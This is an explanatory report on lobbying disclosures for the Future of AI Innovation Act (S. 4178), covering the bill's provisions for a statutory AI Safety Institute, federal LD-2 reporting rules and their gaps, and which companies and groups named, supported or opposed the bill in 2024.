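# Lobbying Disclosures on the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178)

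## What would the bill have done, and what must a lobbying report say?

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) was a bipartisan bill that would have written into law the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a federal office for testing artificial intelligence and developing standards for it. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it on April 18, 2024, with Todd Young of Indiana, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It never became law. Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups lobbied on the bill, and some named it in the public quarterly reports that lobbyists must file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA). These reports identify organisations that lobbied on the bill, but they have no field for which side an organisation took or how much it spent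 on any one bill.

### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department had set up AISI in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, the office was to develop voluntary safety standards for the use of AI and a framework for educating businesses and the public about it. The department had created the office on its own authority, without an act of Congress, so it could also close, rename or redirect it. In 2025 it renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A statute would have prevented the department from changing the office's name, mission or list of tasks unless Congress changed the law.

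S. 4178 would also have doubled, from 15 to 30, the limit in a special NIST authority for hiring technical experts and setting their pay, and extended that authority to the end of 2035. The institute's director could have accepted gifts from public and private sources, subject to conflict-of-interest rules and a ban on gifts from foreign governments. The bill set aside no money for the institute, so its budget would have depended on later appropriations.

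### The main provisions

As introduced, before the Commerce Committee replaced the text with a substitute, the bill would have required the institute to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The institute would also have worked with outside standards bodies on technical standards that took account of a company's size and a system's risks. It was to run its own evaluations, which could include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The evaluations had to cover foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and the institute was to assess the downstream effects of someone else retraining or fine-tuning such a model. It was also to develop guidelines for labelling synthetic images and text, and tools to help agencies track incidents in which AI had caused harm. NIST would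 have had to consult a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups at least once a quarter.

None of these provisions would have imposed obligations on AI developers. The institute would have assessed the effects of AI systems using "publicly available and voluntarily provided information". The bill did not require AI models to be licensed or tested, and under a closing clause NIST would have gained no new enforcement authority. The Covington lawyers said the bill was about "innovation, not regulation".

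Participation in the testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing, would also have been voluntary. Within 180 days of enactment, NIST was to start a testbed programme with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, using the national laboratories' advanced computers and, where necessary, their classified facilities. The programme would have had to give priority to scenarios involving autonomous cyberattacks, weaknesses in AI software, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Vendors of foundation models could have volunteered their models for testing against NIST's existing guide to handling AI risks, the AI Risk Management Framework, and the agencies could have published the findings for a general audience. The bill would have protected trade secrets and confidential business information from forced disclosure. A separate testbed,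 run by NIST and the Department of Energy, would have used AI and automated laboratories to find new materials.

The bill would have directed the Commerce and State Departments and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to seek a coalition of like-minded governments to develop common AI standards. Only countries with adequate intellectual property protection, safety standards and export controls could have joined. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, would have had a year to report on federal laws and rules that impede AI innovation and recommend ways to speed it up.

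The remaining provisions concerned data and prizes. The White House science office would have had to choose 20 datasets that the private sector was unlikely to fund, and agencies would have paid to create or improve them if Congress appropriated the money. The office would also have had to list "grand challenges", with possible subjects ranging from chip design to detecting fentanyl at the border. Agencies would have had to announce at least three prize competitions or similar investments within a year of that list.

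The House counterpart, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024 (H.R. 9497), would have created a comparable federal AI center. An organisation with a stake in the institute therefore had a bill to follow in each chamber.

The bill was broad enough to give very different organisations a reason to lobby. A model developer might care about the evaluations, a cloud company about the standards for computing infrastructure, and a university about the datasets. If they all report only "S. 4178", a reader cannot tell their interests apart. The filing rules address this problem.

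### Who files, and when

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), which contains the LDA, defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying contact is a communication with a member of Congress, congressional staff or certain executive officials about legislation, regulation or other federal business. The employer registers on the lobbyist's behalf. A company with its own lobbyists registers once and counts as both registrant and client, while a lobbying firm registers separately for each client.

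Small lobbying efforts are exempt from registration. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the current thresholds, as set out by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who receive the filings. Since January 2025, an organisation with in-house lobbyists has not had to register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter, nor has a firm for a client that pays it $3,500 or less. The thresholds are adjusted for inflation every four years, so they were slightly lower in 2024.

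Each registrant then files a quarterly activity report, the LD-2, within 20 days after the quarter ends. It must keep filing until it ends its registration, even for quarters when it did no lobbying. The first reports that could list S. 4178 by number covered April to June 2024 and were due on July 22, because July 20 was a Saturday.

### The LD-2, box by box

The second page of the form matters most for tracing a bill, and the filer completes it separately for each issue area. Line 15 gives a general issue code, which the filer picks from a fixed list of areas such as trade or tariffs. One bill can fall under several codes and so appear on several pages of the same report. Line 16 lists specific issues, including bills. Line 17 lists the houses of Congress and the federal agencies that the filer's lobbyists contacted. "Senate" is enough here, and filers do not name individual senators or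 their offices. Line 18 lists the lobbyists who were active in that issue area, with any senior executive or congressional post that a newly listed lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. Line 19 covers the interests of foreign entities.

Filers report the money in a separate part of the form, as one figure for the quarter. A lobbying firm enters its income from the client, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists enters its total lobbying expenses. Filers tick a box for anything under $5,000 and round larger amounts to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000.

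The statute, as reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, calls for a list of specific issues "including, to the maximum extent practicable, a list of bill numbers". The Clerk and the Secretary go further in their guidance. They call a bill number "a required disclosure when the lobbying activities concern a bill" but "not in itself a complete disclosure", since many bills are long and a client may care about a single provision. The instructions for Line 16 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two* state, "Bill numbers alone do not satisfy the requirements for reporting on this line." Filers are supposed to give the number, the title and the sections that interest them. A developer concerned with evaluations would thus have cited section 101 of S. 4178, and a university interested in the datasets would have cited section 201.

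The guidance lacks the force of law, however, and the Clerk and the Secretary cannot enforce the act. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement. In practice a filer can write something as vague as "artificial intelligence policy" on Line 16, and a search for "S. 4178" will then miss the report. Any count of the organisations that named the bill is therefore a minimum for the number that lobbied on it.

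The legal definition of lobbying activities includes research, planning and other background work intended for use in a later lobbying contact, so a report can list a bill on Line 16 even if nobody discussed it with a senator that quarter. The law does not count speeches, published articles or testimony to a committee as lobbying contacts, so an organisation can endorse a bill publicly and have nothing to report.

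### What the form leaves out

The report has no line for a filer's position on a bill, so a group that wanted S. 4178 passed unchanged and a group that wanted it defeated would have made the same entry. The report also doesn't divide the quarterly total among bills. A company that listed S. 4178 beside dozens of others reported one sum for all of them. The agencies listed on Line 17 and the lobbyists named on Line 18 are tied to the issue code, which may cover many bills.

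Trade associations add another difficulty, because an association that lobbies is itself the client, and its members generally do not appear in its quarterly report. A member that pays more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and helps to direct it must be named on the association's registration, or on a public website that the registration cites. A company that only pays its dues does not have to be named.

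Adding up the totals causes a different error, because some money is counted twice. An organisation with in-house lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its expenses, and those firms report the same money as income. In one example from the U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a trade association spends $10,000 on its own staff's lobbying and $7,000 on an outside firm. After rounding, the association would report $20,000 and the firm $10,000. The two reports add up to $30,000, for lobbying that cost $17,000. The share of membership dues that an association uses for lobbying is also counted twice, because the company paying the dues must count that share and the association reports its own spending.

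Lobbying totals are hard to compare between organisations because filers may calculate expenses in three ways. Method A uses the LDA's definitions, which cover only federal lobbying. Charities may choose Method B, and businesses and trade associations may choose Method C. Both use tax-code definitions, which cover fewer federal executive officials but include lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact officials. Filers who choose B or C may not subtract the state and grassroots spending. Two companies with identical federal lobbying could report very different totals if one used Method C and also lobbied against state AI bills. An organisation that chooses Method B or C must use it for the whole calendar year, which makes its quarterly totals for that year comparable with one another.

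### How far the reports can be trusted

GAO audits compliance with the LDA every year. Its latest review, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), covered a random sample of 101 of the 71,497 LD-2 reports filed for the third quarter of 2024 through the second quarter of 2025. S. 4178 was still pending during the first two of those quarters. Auditors interviewed the filers and asked for written evidence of what they had reported.

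Most filers could document what they reported. GAO estimates that they had documents for their income or expenses in 94 percent of reports, for all relevant issue codes in 87 percent, and for all the lobbyists involved in 80 percent. When filers reported contacts with the Senate, they could document them in 84 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for the House and 81 percent for federal agencies. The margins of error are wide because the sample was small. They reach up to 14 percentage points for the agency figure and up to 10 for the others. A missing document is also weak evidence of a false entry, since the law does not require lobbyists to keep records.

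The auditors found that the reported sum was off by $10,000 or more in about 2 percent of the reports with financial documents. An estimated 22 percent of reports may have left out a lobbyist's earlier government post, and filers amended nine of the 101 sampled reports after GAO contacted them. In the previous year's audit, GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025), an estimated 9 percent of reports with financial documents had rounding errors of less than $10,000. Some other figures in that older audit are unreliable, because GAO found in 2026 that it had understated compliance on issue codes, agencies and lobbyists by up to 11 percentage points in its reviews from 2016 to 2024.

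Penalties for breaking the law can reach $200,000 per violation, or five years in prison after a criminal conviction, but they are rare. For the filing years 2016 to 2025, the US Attorney's Office received 12,391 referrals, all for missing activity or contribution reports, so a lobbyist who files on time but is vague on Line 16 faces little risk of a penalty. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of these cases, and officials reported no civil or criminal enforcement action in 2025.

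The audit is also least helpful on line 16. GAO tabulated results for six parts of the form, but not for the list of specific bills. The law does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered or to establish whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place. The 94 percent result is good evidence that documents support the quarterly totals, but it does not show that every organisation that lobbied on S. 4178 listed the bill's number.

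## Which companies and groups named the bill in their reports?

At least four organisations named S. 4178 in their quarterly reports for 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, listed it for the second quarter. IBM and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group for software and data companies, listed it for the third. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, listed it for the fourth. Microsoft reported lobbying on the authorization and funding of the US AI Safety Institute but named no bill. The number is probably higher, since the news site Axios (2024) wrote that the bill "came up in several filings" by tech companies for the third quarter but didn't identify the filers.

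### Three reports for the same quarter

IBM, SIIA and Microsoft signed their reports for July to September 2024 on October 21, the day they were due. All three listed AI legislation under the issue code for the computer industry, but each described its work on the institute differently.

IBM gave the fullest entry. Its *Lobbying Report* (2024), signed by Christina Montgomery, lists "S. 4178, Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024" on Line 16. The bill is one of 16 pending measures on that page, counting a House bill and its Senate companion as one. The others include the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers shared computing power and data for AI work, and bills on deepfakes, children's privacy and quantum research.

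On a separate page for budget issues, IBM also reported lobbying on fiscal 2025 appropriations for the "U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", along with semiconductor incentives, quantum computing and paid family leave. S. 4178 itself carried no funding, so a company that cared about the institute had reason to follow the annual spending bills too.

IBM listed 12 lobbyists on the computer page and four on the budget page, with three appearing on both. For computer issues, they contacted both houses of Congress and 13 federal offices, including NIST and the Commerce Department. For the budget, they contacted both houses and the Labor Department, presumably because of the paid leave. IBM may not have discussed S. 4178 with NIST, since the computer page also covers encryption, cloud computing and NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, any of which could explain the contact.

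SIIA gave much less detail. Its *Lobbying Report* (2024), signed by Christopher Mohr, lists "S.4178" without a title, as the fourth of 13 bill numbers under "Congressional proposals on artificial intelligence". It lists the House counterpart, H.R. 9497, as "the AI Advancement and Reliability Act", without a number. IBM did not list the House bill.

SIIA also reported lobbying on "Congressional proposals on innovation and emerging technologies, including AI" under a second code, for science and technology. Those proposals could include S. 4178 again, or they could be a different set of bills. The association named five lobbyists on its computer page and two on its science page, with Paul Lekas on both.

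Microsoft didn't list S. 4178 or H.R. 9497. The relevant line in its *Lobbying Report* (2024), signed by Conor Magee, is "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute". Congress usually calls a law that establishes an office or programme an authorization, and both bills were of that kind. If Microsoft's lobbyists discussed either one, House and Senate guidance called for the report to include the bill's number.

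They may have discussed the idea without referring to a particular bill. On the same page, Microsoft gave numbers for several other AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act, and marked three proposals "(no bill number)". It gave the institute neither a number nor that label, which suggests that the line describes a topic rather than a specific bill. The company could also have sought the authorization through a larger bill, such as the annual defence act.

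Microsoft's list of contacts does not show which offices it lobbied about the bill. On its page for computer issues, the company listed both houses of Congress and 25 federal agencies and offices, including the Commerce Department. It listed NIST only on its science page, which covers broad issues such as "basic research priorities".

Some of Microsoft's other entries were out of date. The company still listed the fiscal 2024 defence authorization bill, which had become law in December 2023, and America's "Reentry in Paris Climate Agreement", which happened in 2021. Lobbyists evidently carry some entries over from one report to the next, so a bill listed on Line 16 may not have received much attention that quarter. The entry on the institute can't have been very old, because AISI had existed for less than a year when the quarter ended.

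### What a search would find

The reports' wording affects which ones a database search finds. An exact search for "S. 4178" finds IBM's report but may miss SIIA's, which has no space after the "S." A search for the bill's full title finds only IBM's report, because the Chamber shortened the title to "Future of AI Innovation Act" and SIIA left it out. Microsoft's report appears in none of these searches.

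A search for the institute instead of the bill finds Microsoft's report, but only if it uses the same name for the institute as Microsoft did. IBM wrote out "Artificial Intelligence" in the name, Microsoft abbreviated it, and the Chamber used "National Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". SIIA did not mention the institute by name. Finding all four reports therefore requires searching for several spellings of the bill's number and title, as well as several names for the institute.

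Lobbyists' names are also spelled inconsistently. IBM's report lists a Frank "Christinzio" on the budget page and a Frank "Cristinzio" on the computer page, who are almost certainly the same man.

### The Chamber of Commerce

The Chamber filed its second-quarter report on July 22, 2024. It listed S. 4178 under telecommunications, among more than 30 numbered bills on subjects including broadband subsidies, robocalls and drones. The other three organisations listed AI legislation on their computer industry pages, but the Chamber's only entry on that page was about a possible end to Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

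The Chamber also listed the institute on a third page, for science and technology, as one of its "various issues", near appropriations for NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework. It did not mention S. 4178 there, so someone who read only that page would conclude that the Chamber, like Microsoft, had lobbied on the institute without naming a bill.

The Chamber, IBM and SIIA named S. 4178 without citing any sections of the bill, although the filing instructions call for them. Their three entries could refer to the institute, the testbeds, the datasets or the prize competitions.

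The Chamber reported $13.93 million in lobbying expenses for the quarter. It calculated the sum under Method C, which is not limited to federal lobbying, and the report covers more than 20 issue areas, from aerospace to taxation, so probably only a very small share went to S. 4178.

### An AI group that named no bill

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a nonprofit AI policy advocacy group, spent $230,000 on lobbying in the third quarter and named no AI bill. It used the same sentence on the computer and science pages, about "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". On a third page, it listed AI issues in the fiscal 2025 appropriations bills for the Commerce Department and other agencies. Those bills fund NIST, so the entry may well have included money for AISI.

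Nearly all of the group's $230,000 must have gone to AI policy, which makes the figure more informative in that respect than the Chamber's millions. But the report's wording is so general that it could cover S. 4178, H.R. 9497, both or neither, and even a search for the institute's name would not find the report.

Americans for Responsible Innovation listed two lobbyists, Douglass Calidas and Satya Thallam. Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Thallam had been chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee. They reported contacting only the House and Senate, whereas IBM, SIIA, Microsoft and the Chamber also lobbied the Commerce Department.

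### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI named both S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 in its report for the fourth quarter of 2024, according to MIT Technology Review. The company spent $510,000 on lobbying that quarter and $1.76 million over the year. It is fairly likely that the institute was among OpenAI's concerns, since creating a federal AI center was the main thing the two bills had in common. The mention of the bills does not show when OpenAI began lobbying on them.

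Earlier records do not settle that either. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, an entry in the nonprofit newsroom's lobbying database, covers work for OpenAI by two lobbyists, Tony Samp and Steven Phillips. As of June 2024 it listed four bills:

- the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312)
- the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770)
- the CREATE AI Act (S. 2714)
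- the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (H.R. 6936)

The entry does not list S. 4178, but this means little because the first reports that could list it were not due until July. The entry does show a link between OpenAI's lobbying and Congress through Samp, a former senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, who sponsored the CREATE AI Act.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, registered to lobby on March 19, 2024, a month before Cantwell introduced S. 4178, so its registration could not have cited the bill. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024), which describes the lobbying the company expected to do, lists "Artificial intelligence policy" as the specific issue and names one lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, a former counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Any mention of S. 4178 would more likely appear in the company's quarterly reports. A search found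 no quarterly reports for 2024, although Axios reported that Anthropic spent $220,000 on lobbying in the third quarter.

### The reports side by side

The table gives each organisation's total for all its lobbying in the quarter. The figures for IBM and Microsoft come from Axios, which rounded Microsoft's.

| Organisation | Quarter of 2024 | How the bill appears | Total for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
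| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Second | Number and short title; institute listed separately | $13,930,000 |
| IBM | Third | Number and full title; institute's appropriations listed separately | $940,000 |
| SIIA | Third | Number only; House bill by title only | Not found |
| Microsoft | Third | Not named; "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute" | $2.5 million |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Third | Not named; general description of AI governance, plus appropriations | $230,000 |
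| OpenAI | Fourth | Named, together with H.R. 9497 | $510,000 |

The reports are too scattered to show whether lobbying on the bill grew during the year. They include one mention from the second quarter, two from the third and one from the fourth, each by a different organisation. OpenAI's fourth-quarter entry, for example, could mark the start of its work on S. 4178 or the continuation of work it had already reported.

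Axios's reporting partly explains why the bill attracted attention in the autumn. It described S. 4178 and the CREATE AI Act as "top contenders" for any AI legislation that year. Congress was expected to pass little after the November election beyond spending bills and the annual defence act, and AI companies were lobbying on measures that might be attached to those bills. IBM, for example, listed AI provisions in both chambers' fiscal 2025 defence bills. A lobbyist who wanted to add the institute to the defence act could have reported that work under the defence bill's number, where a search for S. 4178 would not find it.

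### Spending from one quarter to the next

Total lobbying budgets moved in different directions over the summer. The second table combines the figures from Axios with the Chamber's own reports.

| Organisation | Second quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | $13.93 million | $14.75 million |
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | $3.3 million | $2 million |
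| IBM | $2 million | $940,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | $660,000 | $450,000 |
| OpenAI | $460,000 | $430,000 |
| Anthropic | $150,000 | $220,000 |
| C3 AI, a business software company | $130,000 | $130,000 |

These sums are a poor measure of interest in S. 4178. IBM's total fell by more than half in the quarter when it listed the bill by number and title, along with the institute's appropriations. The increase at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) is not evidence of more lobbying on AI either. In its third-quarter report, the Chamber also covered health care, foreign relations and homeland security, and added new lobbyists, including Rodney Davis, a former congressman from Illinois.

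OpenAI and Anthropic still spent less on lobbying than the large technology companies. Together they reported $650,000 for the third quarter, about a quarter of Microsoft's total. Oracle spent $2.8 million and Apple $1.9 million. Meta, Amazon and Google spent the most, by Axios's count.

Those three are also the most conspicuous absences from the list of organisations that named the bill. They clearly filed reports, but a search did not find the text of any from 2024, and the same is true of Nvidia and Salesforce. The search also found no 2024 reports from three technology trade groups (the Information Technology Industry Council, BSA and TechNet) or four advocacy groups concerned with AI (the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode). Any of these organisations may have lobbied on S. 4178, and some may have listed it by number.

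## What positions did they take in public?

Nearly all the organisations that took a public position on S. 4178 supported it, from large AI developers to groups that warn of AI's dangers. Many endorsed only its central idea, a permanent AI Safety Institute. The bill's most prominent opponent was Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, who saw it as a step towards European-style regulation.

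### The July letter

On July 29, 2024, two days before the committee voted on the bill, more than 45 organisations wrote to the committee's leaders and those of the House Science Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for technology companies. Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir signed it, but Anthropic and Google did not. The National Retail Federation, Carnegie Mellon University and the consumer group Public Knowledge also signed, as did several groups concerned with severe risks from AI, including the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

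The signatories asked the committees to prioritise giving AISI a basis in law. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) quotes their argument that the institute brings together experts from industry and government to develop voluntary standards, "de-risking adoption of AI technologies". In the same announcement, ITI's president, Jason Oxman, called the institute's work critical to building trust in AI.

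The letter did not mention S. 4178, but the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* described the signatories as "urging passage" of the bill. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), which signed the letter, described it more narrowly as support for authorizing the institute. The committee's reading is understandable, since S. 4178 would have authorized the institute and was about to come to a vote. But a company's signature is not evidence that it also wanted the bill's datasets, prize competitions or international coalition.

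### The October letter

On October 21, ITI and ARI (2024) sent another letter, this time to the leaders of both chambers, asking Congress to authorize AISI before the session ended. It had 66 signatories, including the two organisers. Anthropic and Google now joined, along with Accenture, Cisco, Intel, Hugging Face, Lockheed Martin, SIIA and TechNet, a network of technology executives. The Future of Life Institute, which had signed the earlier letter, did not sign this one.

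This letter cited both S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 by number without choosing between them. The signatories urged the two chambers to agree on a final text that would also provide resources for the institute. They wanted the institute to focus on research and on testing AI systems before their release. Without such a law, they argued, the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules for this powerful technology".

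A smaller coalition wrote to congressional leaders in November, asking Congress to finish work on several AI bills that had already cleared committees, including S. 4178 and H.R. 9497. The Center for AI Policy organised the letter and twelve groups took part, according to the center's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*. SIIA, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute signed, but no major AI developer did.

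### Endorsements of the bill itself

OpenAI was the only large AI developer found to have endorsed S. 4178 in a statement of its own. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, posted the endorsement on LinkedIn within days of the July letter. She wrote that OpenAI had "consistently supported the mission of the institute", as IT Brief New Zealand reported, and that the bill would give the institute the backing of Congress. OpenAI also endorsed the CREATE AI Act and a bill on AI education.

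A search found no separate statements on the bill by Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta or IBM. Their only known support for it is signing the joint letters, so any reasons of their own are unclear.

On July 31, the day of the committee vote, SIIA endorsed the bill by number, calling the institute "a necessary step" towards American leadership on AI safety and security. It gave further reasons in its October 29 letter, *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024). SIIA wanted one federal body to deal with the developers of the most advanced models and to coordinate advice from national security agencies. It also hoped federal action would prevent state laws, which it feared could bring "onerous regulations and liability risk", and gave California as its main example.

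In the same letter, SIIA acknowledged that some members of Congress had concerns about authorizing the institute, but argued that a statute would let Congress define the institute's responsibilities and oversee it more closely. SIIA also asked for more funding, because NIST was drawing on other resources to run AISI and had far less money for it than Britain's institute received. It warned that without more funding, the United States would increasingly rely on Britain to test American companies' models.

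TechNet endorsed both S. 4178 and H.R. 9497. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had written to the four original sponsors of S. 4178 a week after they introduced it. In its *Letter in Support of the “The Future of AI Innovation Act”* (2024), the center praised the testbeds, public data and international cooperation as well as the institute, so its endorsement covered much more of the bill than the joint letters did.

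The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, also liked the bill as introduced. Its *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation* treated the bill mainly as a cybersecurity measure. R Street welcomed the voluntary guidelines for protecting models from attack, testbeds that could reveal whether a model was capable of autonomous cyberattacks, and cooperation with other countries on standards. Its praise was conditional on the government carrying out the bill well, and it urged the AI Safety Institute to keep its standards flexible enough for a fast-changing technology.

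Three of these supporters, SIIA, the Center for Data Innovation and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also endorsed the successor bill, S. 3952. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, collects their statements and includes none from an AI developer.

### Why developers and safety advocates agreed

Developers and safety advocates could both support the bill because it offered each something without requiring them to settle their disagreements about regulation. Companies would have gained a say in voluntary standards and a single federal partner for testing, with no new legal duties. SIIA also hoped to avoid state laws, which gave companies another reason to prefer this kind of federal action.

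Safety advocates wanted a government body with the expertise to examine advanced models. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* noted that the institute had already begun testing major models before release, under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It argued that a lack of resources and formal authorization was holding the institute back. In the center's view, a statute would have protected this work, even if companies remained free to refuse testing.

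Some advocates wanted more than the compromise offered. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, warned that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what either the Senate's institute or the House's center could achieve.

### What the Future of Life Institute wanted changed

That warning comes from a clause-by-clause comparison dated November 14, 2024. Tsalidis and Klein (2024), in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, set the Cantwell-Young substitute, the rewritten version of S. 4178, beside H.R. 9497. They preferred the Senate text on some points and the House text on others:

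| Point | Preferred text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name | S. 4178 | "Safety Institute" matched the names of similar bodies abroad |
| Deadline | S. 4178 | NIST would have had 90 days to set up the institute; the House bill set no date |
| Testing standards | S. 4178 | More detailed, covering areas such as training data and computing infrastructure |
| Security and synthetic content | S. 4178 | Tools against attacks on models, and methods for detecting AI-made content |
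| Testbeds | S. 4178 | The House bill had no testbed programme |
| Hiring | S. 4178 | Up to 30 appointments until 2035, against 15 until 2029 |
| Mission | H.R. 9497 | Broader and more focused on safety |
| Help for federal agencies | H.R. 9497 | Direct support for agencies in reducing AI risks |
| International work | H.R. 9497 | More room for technical cooperation with China |
| Reports to Congress | H.R. 9497 | Covered the whole center and its budget; the Senate bill covered only the testbeds |

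The two authors also criticized both bills. They wanted the office to attack and test models itself, but both texts used less direct verbs, such as "supporting" and "coordinating". They considered the $10 million that the House bill authorized for fiscal 2025 too little. The substitute authorized no fixed sum and did not specify who would lead the institute.

The Future of Life Institute directed its sharpest criticism at the House bill. Its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* called one clause "highly risky" because it would have barred federal and state governments from regulating a company using information the company had given NIST. The Institute feared that officials might be unable to act if testing revealed a serious danger. The substitute contained no such ban, but it protected companies' confidential material from public disclosure. The Institute accepted that protection but wanted an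 exception for sharing information with defence and security agencies.

They also had objections to the substitute's amendments. One, from Cruz, would have barred agencies from promoting certain ideas, such as the view that AI should be designed equitably, which they thought could obstruct useful research. Another would have created a foundation to raise private money for NIST. They welcomed the foundation but wanted strict limits on how it used donations, so that companies could not steer NIST's research.

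Their complaint that a limit of 30 staff was "extremely restrictive" is weaker, because the limit applied to NIST's special authority for hiring technical experts. The institute could presumably have recruited other people through ordinary federal hiring.

### The case against the bill

Cruz objected to the AI bills before the Senate Commerce Committee in his opening statement at its July 31 session, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He credited America's technology boom to a government that had left entrepreneurs free to take risks. He said Europe had chosen closer control, and the American economy had pulled ahead of Europe's by nearly 50 percent in three decades. He thought the bills would lead the United States down Europe's path and help China catch up.

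Cruz also accused the industry of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant for them. He argued that wealthy AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write frameworks and bills, and then applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from smaller competitors. He dismissed AI's existential dangers as "all theoretical" and preferred narrow laws against specific harms, such as his own bill on sexual deepfakes.

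He was concerned that the voluntary standards in S. 4178 might become the basis for regulation. In a recording of the session published by Forbes, he said the bill would let the institute make NIST's AI Risk Management Framework the standard for regulating AI. NIST's guidance on generative AI listed environmental impacts among the risks, so he predicted that developers would eventually face environmental assessments, audits and certification. He also feared that officials would bring in European rules through international agreements that Congress had not approved. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that he called AISI "radical" and said it was run by White House political officials and big technology companies.

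Before Cruz spoke, Cantwell told the committee that the bill "does not include any new requirement on companies". When he proposed amendments, she replied that earlier standards that government and industry developed together had helped the United States lead in innovation, and that agreements with allies would spread American ideas. She also rejected the claim that AI's harms were only theoretical, citing companies that use personal data to charge people more. To show the breadth of support, she noted how hard it was to get Public Knowledge and Palantir to sign the same letter.

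Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor, had made a case closer to Cruz's concerns. She said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill* that the bill would require the government to identify regulations that hindered AI innovation.

Cantwell was right about the bill's immediate effect. Cruz's prediction is harder to dismiss, because another agency or a later Congress could have made a NIST standard mandatory, even though the bill denied NIST new enforcement powers. But that would have required a further decision, and agencies could already borrow from NIST's framework without S. 4178.

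The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. Large developers supported the bill, and in *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*, McKay suggested that OpenAI's involvement could lead to rules favouring established companies, a milder form of Cruz's concern. But the October signatories also included Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which promote openly available models and would have had reason to resist rules that shut out smaller developers. The bill contained no licences or compliance costs that could have shut those developers out, although large companies might have had more influence over the standards.

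The conservative magazine National Review published a further objection, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), the week after the October letter. The article attacked AISI as a body that Congress had never authorized or funded, and accused the industry of wanting it "empowered to regulate". S. 4178 would have answered the first complaint by authorizing the institute. The second did not apply to the bill, which gave the institute no power to regulate.

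A search found no company or trade association that publicly opposed S. 4178. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, testified against Biden's executive order on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. He testified in March, before S. 4178 existed, so his testimony does not show that he opposed the bill.

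### Public positions beside the filings

The table compares these positions with the lobbying reports for 2024. "Not found" means a search did not find the text of a quarterly report, so the organisation may still have named the bill.

| Organisation | Public position | Lobbying report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed the bill; signed the July and October letters | Named the bill |
| SIIA | Endorsed the bill; signed the October and November letters | Named the bill |
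| IBM | Signed the July and October letters | Named the bill |
| Microsoft | Signed the July and October letters | Named the institute only |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Organised the July and October letters; signed the November letter | Named no AI bill |
| TechNet | Endorsed the bill; signed the October letter | Not found |
| Amazon, Meta, Salesforce | Signed the July and October letters | Not found |
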